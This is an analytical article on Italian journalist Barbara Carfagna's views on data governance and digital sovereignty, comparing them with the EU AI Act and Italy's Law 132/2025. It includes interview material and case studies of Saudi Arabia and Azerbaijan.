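# Barbara Carfagna on AI regulation, the EU AI Act and digital sovereignty

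## Who is Barbara Carfagna, and what did she say in 2018 about governing data and platforms?

Barbara Carfagna is an Italian journalist who reads the news on TG1, the news programme of Rai 1, the main channel of Italy's public broadcaster. Much of her other work concerns digital technology, including *Codice: la vita è digitale* ("Code: life is digital"), a late-evening Rai 1 programme she created and hosted about AI, blockchain, quantum computing and digital policy. In talks and interviews she has argued about who should govern data, the large online platforms and AI, and more recently about digital sovereignty, roughly a state's ability to decide what happens to data and technology on its own territory. She gave the earlier of her two long interviews on these questions in November 2018, more than two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's law on AI.

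### Career, *Codice* and Ipazia

Carfagna has a degree in literature and philosophy and teaches a course called Digital Society in the sociology faculty of Sapienza University in Rome, according to a faculty profile, Bologna Business School's *Barbara Carfagna*. She is an honorary member of the Aspen Institute and moderates events for it, for the United Nations and for Ambrosetti, an Italian consultancy and conference organiser. A 2026 speaker profile, Festival dell'Economia's *Barbara Carfagna*, also lists a column in the business daily *Il Sole 24 Ore*, podcasts and programmes for Radio 1, and international reports for TV7 and Speciale TG1, two Rai programmes for longer journalism.

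In 2017 the news site Blitz Quotidiano announced the start of *Codice*, with six late-evening episodes from 28 July on subjects including bitcoin, AI and connected cities. It added that, according to trade sites, good ratings might earn the programme a place in the winter schedule. *Codice* has since reached its tenth edition, according to Zazoom's *Codice presenta Ipazia l’intelligenza artificiale che dialoga con gli ospiti* (2026), an excerpt from an article in the online newspaper Lettera43.

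That edition featured Ipazia (Italian for Hypatia), an AI avatar on the set that answers in real time and asks guests questions. In September, Adnkronos' *Chi è e cosa può fare Ipazia* (2026) reported that Ipazia may later let users of RaiPlay, the streaming service of the public broadcaster Rai, query ten years of interviews and reports. The method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the programme's own material from those ten years for passages relevant to a question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Carfagna, who has reported on this kind of technology for years, described the project for Engage's *L'AI entra in televisione* (2026), which called it a test.

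### How much each kind of record shows

Carfagna has produced a lot of material, but most of it is poor evidence of what she thinks. The best evidence is interviews in which she answers the questions. Two of these are long, one she gave in Bologna in 2018 and a later one that the journalist Arturo Di Corinto included in his doctoral thesis. Her signed columns are also good evidence because she chose the words, although columnists often use half their space to explain someone else's argument.

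Her broadcasts are harder to use as evidence of her views, because on *Codice* she picks a subject and asks the questions, and the guests make most of the claims. One episode, "Alieni" ("Aliens"), was about young people whose parents no longer understand them. According to the programme notice carried by Prima Pagina News, they rank work eighth among their values, have little sex and give the environment priority over their own well-being. The notice also lists the people Carfagna would discuss this with. A viewer can infer that she found the subject worth an hour of television, but the notice doesn't show whether she accepts the description.

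Moderating an event is even weaker evidence of her own views. On 29 September 2022 she interviewed Francesco Ubertini, president of the computing consortium Cineca, Antonio Zoccoli, president of the physics institute INFN, and Maurizio Sobrero, president of the Ecosister project, on a stage set up by the regional government of Emilia-Romagna. The programme, Regione Emilia-Romagna's *Quale società futura con i Big Data* (2022), shows only that she asked them about big data. Ipazia's answers call for even more caution, because they blend ten years of other people's statements with a language model's phrasing.

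### The Bologna talk and interview

On 15 November 2018 Carfagna opened a series of public talks at Bologna Business School with a speech called "Datacracy". The school's announcement, *Innovation Talks. Barbara Carfagna* (2018), promised a discussion of the "government of data", the risks of new technologies and the future of democracy, and named Philip Morris Italia as partner in organising the event. She gave the school an interview the same day, which it published in December as *Dialogs. Barbara Carfagna* (2018). The school's write-up of the talk, *Barbara Carfagna explains Datacracy* (2018), mixes direct quotations with the school's own prose. Many of its most vivid details are outside the quotation marks, so they may not be her words.

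The invitation, Bologna Business School's *Datacracy* (2018), listed speeches in Italian and English with simultaneous translation. The interview's English also reads like a translation from Italian, so its individual words are weak evidence of what Carfagna meant.

The interviewer began with "Onlife", Carfagna's TG1 report on daily life in Singapore, and asked whether people who give up some freedom for welfare and security were accepting the same promises that some political regimes had made before. She thought they partly were. According to Bologna Business School's transcript, she said the new element was that the state regulates behaviour without violence, by closely studying data and human nature. She had reported from Cambodia in 2001, and believed that Pol Pot would have used such a system instead of violent repression if it had been available to him.

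She immediately followed this apparent condemnation of Singapore with mitigating circumstances. The country, she said, has scarce natural resources, severe environmental difficulties and four or five ethnic groups living together. She said that emergency had made the society efficient, with technology developed with MIT's help, and that the city had become almost an open-air experiment for MIT and Silicon Valley.

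Only some of Carfagna's examples support her claim that Singapore steers people by understanding them. Bologna Business School's account of the talk describes sensors that check whether ageing taxi drivers can still drive efficiently; those who cannot are offered other work or retirement. Steep automatic tolls, linked to a credit card in the car, keep drivers off certain roads. People who drop rubbish have to wear a fluorescent jacket with the word "LITTERER" on it. None of this is violent, but the tolls and the jacket are penalties, and a government can impose them without studying human nature closely. The taxi sensors fit her claim better, as does a government app that, by the same account, builds algorithms from citizens' behaviour.

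### Commercial logic and the "different sovereignty"

Singapore matters to her argument because she expected its methods to reach every country soon, more or less completely, through what the English text calls "large digital societies". The Italian word is probably *società*, which also means "companies", and that reading makes much better sense. It also matches the talk, in which she said that Europeans watch all this as if it were happening far away, under dictatorships, while "7 sisters" already hold the data of millions of people and can anticipate their desires. She did not name the seven, but Italians know the phrase as an old label for the big oil companies. She was comparing them to firms that grew powerful by controlling a resource that states depended on.

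From this she drew her most political claim of 2018, that the big technology companies centralise data and manage it in a way that makes states lose "power and meaning", resulting in "a different sovereignty". She had not yet said what a state should own or build to regain that power.

She complained that these companies build the digital world around commerce and efficiency, without a "human project", a phrase she took from Luciano Floridi, the Italian philosopher of information. His influence on her goes well beyond that phrase. He coined "onlife" for a life in which being online and being offline are no longer separate, and popularized "infosphere" as a term for the whole environment of information. Her digital column *Infosfera*, which Festival dell'Economia's *Follow on demands* (2024) lists among her work for Rai 1, takes its name from the second term. At TEDx Trento in 2018 she spoke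 about "hyperhistory", his term for an age in which societies depend on information technology to function. In Bologna she used the word to distinguish people who live with an awareness of data from those who still live in history and have no idea what is going on.

She also said that humans would soon play only a small part in this environment. By 2020, she said, there would be about 7 billion people and 50 billion or more connected agents, so an extraterrestrial who got in touch through the internet would be talking to machines.

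Carfagna's diagnosis of a missing human project is clear enough: the builders of these systems optimise for sales and efficiency, and nobody has the job of asking whether people live better. But she did not say what such a project would contain, who would write it, or what a platform would have to do differently under it, so the diagnosis gives regulators almost no guidance on what to require.

### Algorithms that repeat the past

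Carfagna was less worried about the effects of personalised technology than her interviewer, who suggested that satisfying people's tastes so precisely might flatten them. She found this hard to believe because, she said, people have too many facets and will go on doing what they want provided they understand the mechanisms around them. She cited Twitter, which analysed her data and gave her something like a personal press review. She did mention a "Society of Oracles", in which an algorithm tells people what is stressing them so as to nudge them towards healthier behaviour, and a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa learns when they get up and what they cook in order to guide their purchases.

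Her narrower objection was that an algorithm that predicts from past behaviour tends to entrench it, including habits that benefit no one. When a platform groups people with others who share their opinions, she argued, it strengthens their existing prejudices. This creates demand for fake news, because somebody can manufacture truths to fit what each group wants to hear. She blamed this process for recent political "disasters" without saying which ones.

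Software sorts people by past behaviour on its own, whereas fake news needs an author with a motive. She did not show how much of the damage comes from each, which leaves a gap between the steps of her argument. Her solution is weaker still. She expected properly developed AI to bring more creativity, because it would rest on constant learning and "not be based on an algorithm". But a learning system is an algorithm, and it learns mostly from records of what people have already done. Constant learning can help a system detect sooner that somebody has changed, but it does not remove the bias towards the past that she had just described. Ipazia, which composes its answers from a ten-year archive, has the same limit by design.

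### "Hacking" free will, and China

Asked what frightened her most, Carfagna named the use of technology in politics and in what the English text calls "disciplinary realities", presumably settings where an authority enforces conduct. She saw a possibility of "hacking" free will there. She cited a forecast by Hiroshi Ishiguro, who directs a robotics laboratory at Osaka University. He expects society to split into a ruling class able to program machines and talk with them, and a "biological mass" that lives on a state income and follows what others have imagined. Carfagna said this forecast worried her, but she did not claim it would come true.

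She then said that China's social rating is "even worse". She was comparing it with Ishiguro's divided society, which she had just described, but her answers suggest she also thought it worse than Singapore, since she found mitigating circumstances for Singapore and none for China. Bologna Business School's account of the talk describes an experiment in one Chinese village, where everyone starts with 1,000 points and loses some whenever webcams, social media or facial recognition pick up undesirable behaviour. At 500 points a person can no longer buy a plane or train ticket, and they may later lose a partner or a job because of their damaged reputation. One village is weak evidence for judging a country, but her reason for the judgement does not depend on the number of points. She said the system is very invasive and that people born inside it will no longer recognise it or question it.

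Her remaining worry was that Singapore's computer system, which people now program and manage, might one day manage itself and bypass them. She said only that this could not be ruled out.

She also saw benefits in the technology. In the same interview, she predicted that Italian craftsmanship would become the basis of luxury while digital tools improved the processes around it, and that blockchain could help buyers abroad tell real Italian products from counterfeits. She recalled a Japanese nursing home where residents preferred exercising with robots because a machine could not judge their disabilities. She saw "a world of extraordinary opportunities" for people who were then 20.

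### Her remedy: awareness, and a structure above nations

One of Carfagna's two proposals was public awareness. She said that telling people what goes on around them would, "in some way", limit the possibility of others regulating them without their knowledge. In the talk she left out that qualification, saying that only awareness could give society the right direction and that this was a task for good journalism. As a journalist who makes a programme explaining technology, she has an obvious stake in this view, but that is no reason to think it false. Her own remark about China is a better objection. If people born into a rating system stop questioning it, awareness has to come before the system does, or at least while many people remember life without it. Awareness also may not be enough, because people who know exactly how a platform profiles them may have no other platform to use.

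Marco Roccetti, the computer scientist who shared the stage with her, objected that people had grown used to discussing the harms of technology and paid too little attention to its benefits. He cited research that attributed an increase in interracial relationships to social networks.

Carfagna made her other proposal when the interviewer asked whether digital technology would do away with borders and governments, and whether humanity could then regulate itself. She did not think it could. Given how companies and states are building the digital world, she argued, nobody can guarantee safety and democracy without a "superstructure", and building it cannot be left to individual governments. She called for a political project above the nations, with supranational organisations like those that already exist in defence and human rights. She acknowledged that this would be difficult because nationalism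 was gaining strength just as digital technology broke down boundaries, and dictatorships were growing more efficient.

Carfagna did not explicitly say why single governments can't govern data and platforms alone, but the talk suggests that states are already losing power to companies that work across their borders. Singapore complicates this argument because, by her own account, it governs its citizens' data very thoroughly. But it does not protect them from the state. This is a stronger case for governance above the national level than the one in her talk, since a government that benefits from watching its citizens is poorly placed to limit that surveillance.

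She did not say what powers the proposed body would have, who would belong to it or how it would enforce its rules, and the two precedents work differently. NATO, the obvious example in defence, is an alliance whose members decide by consensus and keep command of their own forces. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints from individuals and issues judgments that bind the losing state. A data body modelled on NATO would coordinate governments, while one modelled on the court would let citizens bring cases against governments. Neither would bind technology companies directly. Admitting China would give it a say in the rules, but excluding it would leave the system she considered worst beyond the body's reach. The European Union is closer to her description than either precedent because it already makes law above its member states and can fine companies that break it, but she did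 not mention it in the interview.

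## What does she mean by digital sovereignty, and can a country have it without its own technology?

In 2018 Carfagna said that large technology companies were taking power from states, but she did not say what a state would need to get it back. About seven years later, Di Corinto put the same six open questions to her and five other Italian specialists in *Sovranità digitale e guerra algoritmica* ("Digital sovereignty and algorithmic warfare"). She came much closer to an answer there, defining digital sovereignty and using two countries to illustrate how a state might get part of it.

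The thesis is from the academic year 2024–25 and gives no date for the interview. Carfagna mentions the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in September 2024, so she answered after that, and the bibliography runs to late December 2025. Her answers contain lettered lists and footnotes, which suggests she wrote them herself. If so, their wording is better evidence of her views than the translated transcript from Bologna. But the interview has no follow-up questions, and the interviewer already knew her. *Difesa digitale* (2022), a post on his website dicorinto.it, announces a July 2022 conversation about cyber defence on *Codice*, in which he and an Italian general took part.

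### A definition that few states can meet

Carfagna defines digital sovereignty as a state's ability "to impose its own architecture" on data, infrastructure, critical technologies and platforms. A state that has it can decide who collects, processes and governs information, and how. She says this is necessary to protect privacy, free expression and security, because the interfaces of the large platforms now redefine those rights. She therefore concludes that most states cannot achieve it.

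She does not explain "architecture", but her reason suggests what she means. A constitution can protect speech, but a platform's ranking software determines whether anybody sees a post. Even when a privacy law requires consent, the position of a button affects how many people give it. Engineers make these choices long before a case reaches a court, and they usually work in another country.

Other people use the term for something easier to achieve. Massimo Marotti, a director at Italy's national cybersecurity agency who answered the same questions, speaks of containing and offsetting outside influence over technologies that handle data. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for the subject, means fewer risky dependencies and more European capacity, in areas from chips to cloud services (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Technological sovereignty is not about isolation, EU digital chief says*).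 These are matters of degree, since a country can gradually become less dependent. Carfagna's wording sounds more like a threshold, although she also speaks of "complete" digital sovereignty, which implies that a country can have it in part.

Her definition mentions only states. In *La sovranità digitale europea*, Alpini (2022) asked on what terms one can properly speak of European digital sovereignty when the concept of sovereignty belongs to the state. Carfagna doesn't address this problem, although she called in 2018 for a political structure above the nations. According to Bosco (2026), in *Cinque anni di sovranità tecnologica in Italia e in Europa*, the European Commission nevertheless adopted the Union's first formal definition of technological sovereignty on 3 June 2026, along with a package covering chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software.

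### What a state loses without it

In describing the risks of lacking digital sovereignty, Carfagna said that a state that loses control of its citizens' and institutions' data also gives away the capacity to influence them. This allows manipulation, she said, and the country loses both national security and economic competitiveness. Her point about influence recalls her earlier worry about "hacking" free will.

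She mentions competitiveness at the end of her sentence but gives no argument for it. In the same thesis, Marco Ramilli, who founded a company that detects deepfakes, argues that if a country does not build digital businesses, the wealth, jobs and know-how go to foreign ones, and talented young people have less reason to stay.

She had no doubt that algorithmic warfare threatens the basic functions of states. Di Corinto uses that term for cyberattacks, disinformation and the lethal use of AI. Carfagna listed attacks on infrastructure, disinformation, and attacks on individuals with sensitive expertise or skills useful in war. None of the other five interviewees mentioned this last kind of attack. She added that the damage depends on how well a country trains its population, which is close to the argument for public awareness she had made in Bologna.

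### How Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan go about it

Carfagna takes it as given that a country cannot have complete digital sovereignty without technology it owns and controls. She therefore found it interesting "as a journalist" to explore two countries that use both American and Chinese technology and concentrate on managing data.

Carfagna says both countries start by requiring the data of citizens and public bodies to stay physically within their borders. She cites Saudi Arabia's Cloud First Policy as an example. But a "cloud first" policy is normally a rule that public bodies should prefer cloud services when they buy computing, which is separate from where the servers are. The Saudi rule on location may well be in another document.

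They also restrict outside access to the data and require global providers to obtain a local licence, which the government can withdraw. A company that serves a country from abroad can ignore the regulator for a long time, but one with a licence and a data centre there risks losing them if it does. In Azerbaijan, she adds, state or semi-state agencies run public cloud systems themselves, though on foreign software.

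Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan both choose suppliers from several geopolitical blocs so as not to depend too much on one. Saudi Arabia works with Google Cloud, Oracle and IBM, with China's Huawei and, unofficially, with Israeli cybersecurity start-ups. Azerbaijan has European, Turkish, Israeli and Russian suppliers. Carfagna lists no American or Chinese company for Azerbaijan, although she had introduced both countries as users of American and Chinese technology.

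Each country also puts public bodies, which she calls strategic filters, between the foreign supplier and the domestic user. She names SDAIA, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority, and two bodies in Azerbaijan, the digital development agency IDDA and the state-owned company AzInTelecom. These bodies make foreign technology serve national priorities, often by adapting it, auditing it and translating it into the local language. Only auditing could uncover a hidden weakness, and how much it uncovers depends on what the supplier lets the auditors see.

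The state also keeps control of access to public services. People log in through national identity systems (Nafath and Absher in Saudi Arabia, and systems connected to the ASAN public service network in Azerbaijan) and then use unified government portals. Carfagna says the state keeps this control even where the services run on foreign clouds.

Finally, both countries are training local specialists and using tax incentives to attract foreign research centres, so that they will depend less on outsiders in the medium to long term. She mentions the Saudi Digital Academy and the Azerbaijan Cybersecurity Academy, which works with the Technion in Israel. This is the only measure on her list that could eventually give either country its own technology.

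Carfagna's only sources for these claims are the name of the Saudi policy and links to two online videos, and official documents are unlikely to confirm an unofficial supplier. Even if all her claims are right, the two governments do not impose an architecture, because foreign companies design the cloud software and most of the technology beneath it. The governments decide where records stay, who may sell and how citizens log in, which gives them considerable control over data but much less over the systems that process it.

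### Foreign suppliers under foreign law

Even when a country stores its data at home, a foreign supplier's government may be able to get it. Luca Sambucci, who founded an AI security company, says in the thesis that laws such as the US CLOUD Act make it "more than possible" for others to make off with a country's data. He is loosely describing a legal order. Under the 2018 Act, US authorities can require a provider within US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, wherever the servers are. If a Saudi ministry keeps its records in a Riyadh data centre run by an American company, US authorities could therefore order the company to hand over any records it controls.

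A ministry can reduce this exposure by encrypting its files and keeping the keys, so that the provider can hand over only unreadable text. This works well for storage but less well for processing, because a computer generally has to decrypt data before working on it. The arrangement Carfagna describes in Azerbaijan, where a national operator runs foreign software, may go further because the foreign company need not hold the data at all, although it still writes the software updates.

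Michele Colajanni, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Bologna, is harsher about local storage. He says Europe claims sovereignty over data while American and Chinese companies run the services that process it. In his view, Europe has "resolved" this contradiction by putting servers on European territory, a solution he would prefer not to comment on.

Using several suppliers from rival blocs helps only if one can replace another. If an American company runs the hospital records and a Chinese one runs the telephone network, the country depends on two companies instead of one, and either can stop something essential. Sambucci explains that replacement gets harder over time because, as systems work together more closely, it costs more to remove one without breaking the rest.

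*Dal modello alla fabbrica* (SIPOTRA, 2026), an article on Italian industry, defines sovereignty mainly as the ability to change supplier when contracts, politics or technology make that necessary, along with the ability to choose which dependencies to accept and to check where data resides and who has access to it. On this view, a country can rely heavily on foreign infrastructure and AI models and still be sovereign, and pursuing self-sufficiency would waste limited resources. This is close to what Carfagna finds interesting in her two examples, but she does not say whether Saudi Arabia could drop Google or Huawei if it had to.

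Rules about data, even those that keep all of it inside a country's borders, don't help when a foreign government cuts off access to the AI model that processes it. The Trump administration did something like this in 2026, when it limited access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models for people without US citizenship. In *Le facili sirene della sovranità tecnologica*, da Empoli (2026) writes that the decision was a particular shock for Europeans, who have no comparable models.

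The Lebanese pagers show the same limit in hardware. Israel had hidden explosives in devices that Hezbollah then bought, and rules on data hosting would not have helped detect them. Carfagna says that states should control production chains to avoid such episodes, and she favours building independent technological capacity, especially in the military. She presents managing data as what a country can do while it lacks that control and capacity, but she does not think it is enough.

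### Control for whom

Carfagna called digital sovereignty an opportunity for the Internet when asked whether it was a risk or an opportunity, "except when it serves to justify authoritarian attitudes". She had just described two authoritarian states: Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, and Azerbaijan, where the Aliyev family has held the presidency since 1993.

She says her interest in both is journalistic and concerns how countries manage data when they own little of the technology. She does not recommend either as a political model. She also does not ask whether her exception covers them, though they are obvious candidates.

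The same tools serve both purposes. Di Corinto writes that China and Russia also demanded local storage of their users' data, citing sovereignty. He describes a Chinese identity platform, launched in July 2025, that lets the state map every user's online activity in real time without going through intermediaries. A national identity system stops a foreign company from controlling access to public services, but it also gives a government one place from which to follow a citizen or shut them out. Absher, one of the systems on Carfagna's list, became notorious abroad in 2019 because Saudi men could use it to allow or refuse travel by women under their guardianship.

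This is a problem for her claim that digital sovereignty is necessary for privacy and free expression. She never says it is sufficient, so a sovereign state that spies on its people does not refute her, but a person whose privacy depends on the state's lack of control might. Di Corinto recounts that in June 2025 Vladimir Putin ordered a state messaging service to replace Telegram and WhatsApp, which would bring Russians' data under government control. By Carfagna's definition this makes Russia more sovereign, but a Russian dissident has good reason to prefer a foreign app. Her claim is much more plausible where courts and elections can restrain the government.

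Michele Mezza, a journalist and university teacher whom Di Corinto also interviewed, avoids this problem by defining digital sovereignty as a state's ability to let its citizens choose and customise digital systems independently. Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan might fall short of that definition. Carfagna describes what their governments can do with data but says almost nothing about what their citizens can do.

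### Colajanni's case against the whole idea

Colajanni is the only one of the six who thinks national and European regulation cannot deliver digital sovereignty. He calls sovereignty in technology an unrealisable "political mirage". A modern digital service combines hundreds of components, and no country, not even the United States or China, controls all of them.

Carfagna has already conceded most of this, since she says that most states cannot achieve digital sovereignty. He goes further and says that no state can have complete control, which is probably more accurate. In response, she looks for the parts a state can still control, while he thinks that talk of European digital sovereignty is "vain chatter" until somebody produces a concrete plan.

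His second argument is that AI models are available, sometimes openly, but Europe lacks the data that others have gathered from fifty years of personal computers, twenty years of smartphones and a few years of smart home and wearable devices. He says closing that gap is difficult and perhaps impossible. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants European companies to build rival AI systems, but it matters less to Carfagna's position, because a state can still decide who collects new data. Some of the old data is also losing its value, as a phone's movements in 2009 reveal little about what its owner will buy now.

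Colajanni shows how absurd he finds the project by imagining a real countermeasure, a smartphone that every citizen would have to use, with only European electronics, software and apps. The joke works against complete self-sufficiency, but a government can run its own identity system or hold its own encryption keys without forcing anyone to change phones.

Colajanni's demand for a plan is harder for Carfagna to meet. She lists what two foreign governments do, but does not say which of those measures Italy should copy, what they would cost or which should come first. Colajanni does not offer much of a plan either. He says countries without control of digital technology are "destined to succumb", and his main hope is a broader general education that teaches people to think critically.

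Ramilli's answer lies between theirs. He thinks it an illusion that Italy could replace the infrastructure that large foreign companies have already built, but he doesn't think using other people's technology is enough, and he wants Italy to create the conditions in which the next important technology could start there. The journalist Federica Meta (2026) reports in *In Europa la corsa alla sovranità tecnologica rischia di incepparsi* that the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, names energy, raw materials and capital as the main obstacles to European digital industries. The think tank also warns that the EU's initiatives are too fragmented, and regards private investment as the key to greater autonomy.

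### The question on *Codice* in August 2026

Carfagna returned to the subject on television. On 7 August 2026, Adnkronos' *Barbara Carfagna presenta 'Codice' su Rai1* (2026) announced an episode on topics from hybrid threats on NATO's eastern flank to digital autonomy. The headline attributes to her the question of whether Europe can be sovereign without controlling technologies.

This is nearly the same problem that had led her to Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan, now applied to Europe. The phrasing may suggest "no", but a question asked on air is weak evidence of what she thinks.

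Europe is unlikely to escape the problem soon. A report from Italy's Chamber of Deputies describes how vulnerable the continent is, and its reliance on American cloud services will increase between now and 2028, according to Domani's *Su digitale e tecnologie l’Europa continua a pagare il “pizzo”*. If that forecast is right, European governments will spend the next few years making rules for systems that foreign companies build, much as Carfagna says the Saudi and Azerbaijani governments do.

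## What has she said about European and Italian AI rules?

Carfagna herself has made no known statement about the AI Act or Law 132/2025, Italy's national AI law, and her silence does not show that she supports or opposes either. She has had opportunities to comment. The Act had been in force for at least six weeks when she answered Di Corinto's questions. Her August 2026 episode of *Codice* aired eleven days after a large amendment to the Act took effect, but Adnkronos' summary of the episode does not mention the Act.

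Two of her answers to Di Corinto concern regulation in general. One is about whether a free internet and digital sovereignty are compatible, and the other about how to respond to cyberattacks, disinformation and the abuse of AI.

### "The European challenge"

When Di Corinto asked whether it is possible to guarantee a free and open internet without giving up digital sovereignty, Carfagna called this "the European challenge". She said it is too early to tell whether it is working, partly because nobody knows how AI agents will evolve and operate, or how far it will be possible to "interfere". Agents are AI programs that carry out whole tasks with little supervision, such as booking a trip or writing and running software.

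"Working" implies that Europe is already trying something, but she does not say what. She could mean the AI Act, the EU's data protection law, its rules for platforms or all three, so her answer isn't a verdict on the Act. She also doesn't say what would count as success. A fair test might be whether Europeans can still use foreign services freely while the companies that provide them follow European rules.

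Ramilli was much more confident and answered "absolutely yes". He distinguishes the network from what people build on it, and argues that a country can keep access open and traffic neutral while governing data, technology ownership and the ethics of applications. This is persuasive for cables and routing but less so for platforms, because a rule about what a platform may show also governs what people can read.

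Sambucci warned that rigid national policies could turn the global network into "a sum of regional intranets". But he thought sovereignty could offset the power of the few companies that already control much of the internet, if countries coordinated it. Carfagna's caution is easier to defend than Ramilli's certainty, since Ramilli's argument shows only that the two goals can coexist in principle.

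Her point about agents raises a real difficulty for the AI Act, which classifies many systems by the purpose their makers intend. A program sold to rank job applicants is high-risk, but an employer can also ask a general assistant, which normally isn't high-risk, to rank them. Under the Act, a company that puts a system to a new, high-risk use can take on the maker's duties, but somebody first has to notice that the use has changed. This is harder with agents because the software may choose many of the intermediate steps itself.

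The Act also covers part of what she probably meant by "interfere". It requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can intervene or halt them, with a stop button or something similar. This helps only if the person notices the problem in time, and an agent can send many messages while nobody is watching.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

In *L'Unione europea e l'intelligenza artificiale*, a briefing for the regional council of Umbria, Carlone (2025) describes the EU AI Act as the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and imposes greater duties on higher-risk AI systems.

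The Act bans the riskiest practices outright. The next tier, high-risk uses, includes hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and border control, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Companies that make high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and provide for human oversight. A third group is subject to transparency rules. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake generally has to disclose it. Most other software, such as spam filters, has no specific duties. Under separate rules, makers of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots, must document them and publish a summary of their training material.

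Two of the AI Act's bans cover things that frightened Carfagna in 2018, although she is not known to have made the connection. One prohibits social scoring when the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. Refusing somebody a train ticket because a webcam caught them dropping litter would probably qualify on both counts. The other prohibits AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, which is close to her "hacking" of free will. Because of the harm requirement, this ban is unlikely to cover a voice assistant that learns when its owner cooks in order to sell her groceries, or a feed that gradually strengthens its readers' prejudices.

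A company that uses a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3%. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Its high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also banned AI "nudification" apps from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

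Carfagna's remark that it is too early to judge fits the AI Act well, whether or not she had it in mind, because the Act's most demanding duties don't apply yet.

### Italy's Law 132/2025

The first article of Parlamento italiano's *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025) lays down principles for researching, testing, developing, adopting and applying AI. It promotes "correct, transparent and responsible" use centred on human beings, and provides for oversight of economic and social risks and of effects on fundamental rights. Courts and authorities must interpret and apply the law in line with the AI Act.

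Italy also chose not to add duties for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the Act. That left Parliament to decide related matters, such as which authorities enforce the rules, what counts as a crime and how public bodies buy AI.

The law names two authorities. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) promotes AI and oversees the bodies that assess whether systems meet the rules. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) supervises the market, carries out inspections and can impose penalties. The central bank and the market and insurance regulators continue to supervise finance.

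AgID and ACN are both government agencies. The data protection authority, which is independent of the government, had put itself forward for the job. The choice matters because Carfagna's account of digital sovereignty leaves open who protects citizens when their own state misuses data. The authority keeps its powers over personal data, but a ministry that buys a dubious AI system will answer to agencies under the same government on many other matters.

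### Her remedies beside the two laws

When asked how to respond to cyberattacks, disinformation and the abuse of AI, Carfagna put training and awareness first, "without doubt". She then listed effective sanctions, control of production chains, trust in international cooperation "if well placed", and control over data by those without technology of their own. Her answer is two sentences long and doesn't explain any item or mention a law. Any similarities between her list and the AI Act or Law 132/2025 therefore don't show what she thinks of those laws.

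As adopted in 2024, the AI Act required companies that supply or use AI to make sure, as far as they could, that their staff understood it well enough. In its Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the Commission sought to replace this with a softer duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training. Carfagna was talking about the whole population, but even the original duty covered only people who handle AI at work, so it would not help a pensioner who receives a fake video of a minister.

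Law 132/2025 goes somewhat further by instructing the government to provide for AI literacy and training in later decrees. Marotti's answer to the same question was knowledge, the development of people's cognitive abilities, "and a lot of money". Money is the most obvious gap, because Parliament wanted most of the law carried out without new public spending.

Her phrase "effective sanctions" could mean fines on companies, prison for individuals or measures against hostile states, and the question covered all three kinds of offender. The AI Act's fines are large enough to worry even a very big company, but they punish firms that supply or use AI in breach of its rules and are useless against a military hacking unit with no European turnover. Since 2019 the EU has had a separate system for such cases that lets it freeze the assets of people and organisations behind serious cyberattacks and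 ban the individuals from travelling to the EU.

Law 132/2025 makes it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to harm someone by spreading deceptive AI-made images, video or audio of them without their consent. It also raises the penalty for interfering with citizens' political rights through deception if AI is used. These rules cover some disinformation, but prosecutors have to find the author, who may be anonymous and abroad.

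**Control of production chains.** The AI Act places duties on the companies that build, import, sell and adapt an AI system, which it calls the value chain. An importer of a high-risk system must check that the maker has assessed it properly, and component suppliers must generally give the maker the information it needs to comply. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the maker's responsibilities.

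The AI Act's value-chain duties resemble Carfagna's remedy mostly in name. She was thinking of the exploding pagers in Lebanon, and importers' paperwork about software would not have revealed explosives in a battery. She was also particularly concerned with the military, but the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Other European laws on the cybersecurity of products and essential services come closer to her remedy, though they too are mainly about digital weaknesses. Most of the value-chain duties concern high-risk systems, so the Omnibus has delayed them along with the other high-risk rules.

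The AI Act does more for international cooperation than her short answer may suggest. It binds 27 countries and applies to companies elsewhere that sell AI in the Union. An office inside the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so an American company cannot choose the most lenient national regulator for them. Within Europe, this is fairly close to the structure above nations that she called for in 2018.

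Outside Europe, cooperation is much weaker. The United States and the United Kingdom signed the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI alongside the EU, but the convention leaves enforcement largely to each country. Carfagna's condition that trust should be well placed is sensible, but she doesn't say how to tell which partners deserve it.

The AI Act does not require anyone to keep data in Europe. Its data rules for high-risk systems concern quality, such as whether the training data represents the people the system will be used on. A company can meet them with servers in Virginia, though it must also follow EU data protection law, which restricts transfers of personal data abroad.

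Under Law 132/2025, public bodies choosing AI suppliers should favour those that keep and process strategic data in data centres in Italy and have backup arrangements there too. This preference doesn't apply to sales between private companies. An earlier version of the bill would have required AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy, but the Chamber of Deputies removed that rule before the final vote.

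Italy has thus adopted a milder form of the compulsory local storage that Carfagna described in Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan. The effect of this preference will depend on which data officials count as strategic, a term the law does not define. Italy's cybersecurity agency already classifies public data as strategic if its loss or exposure could damage national security. If officials follow that scheme, a town's parking records can be stored almost anywhere. The law also does not require the supplier to be Italian, so a public body could satisfy the preference by using an American company's data centre in Milan, which could leave the data subject to the US CLOUD Act.

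### Innovation and protection

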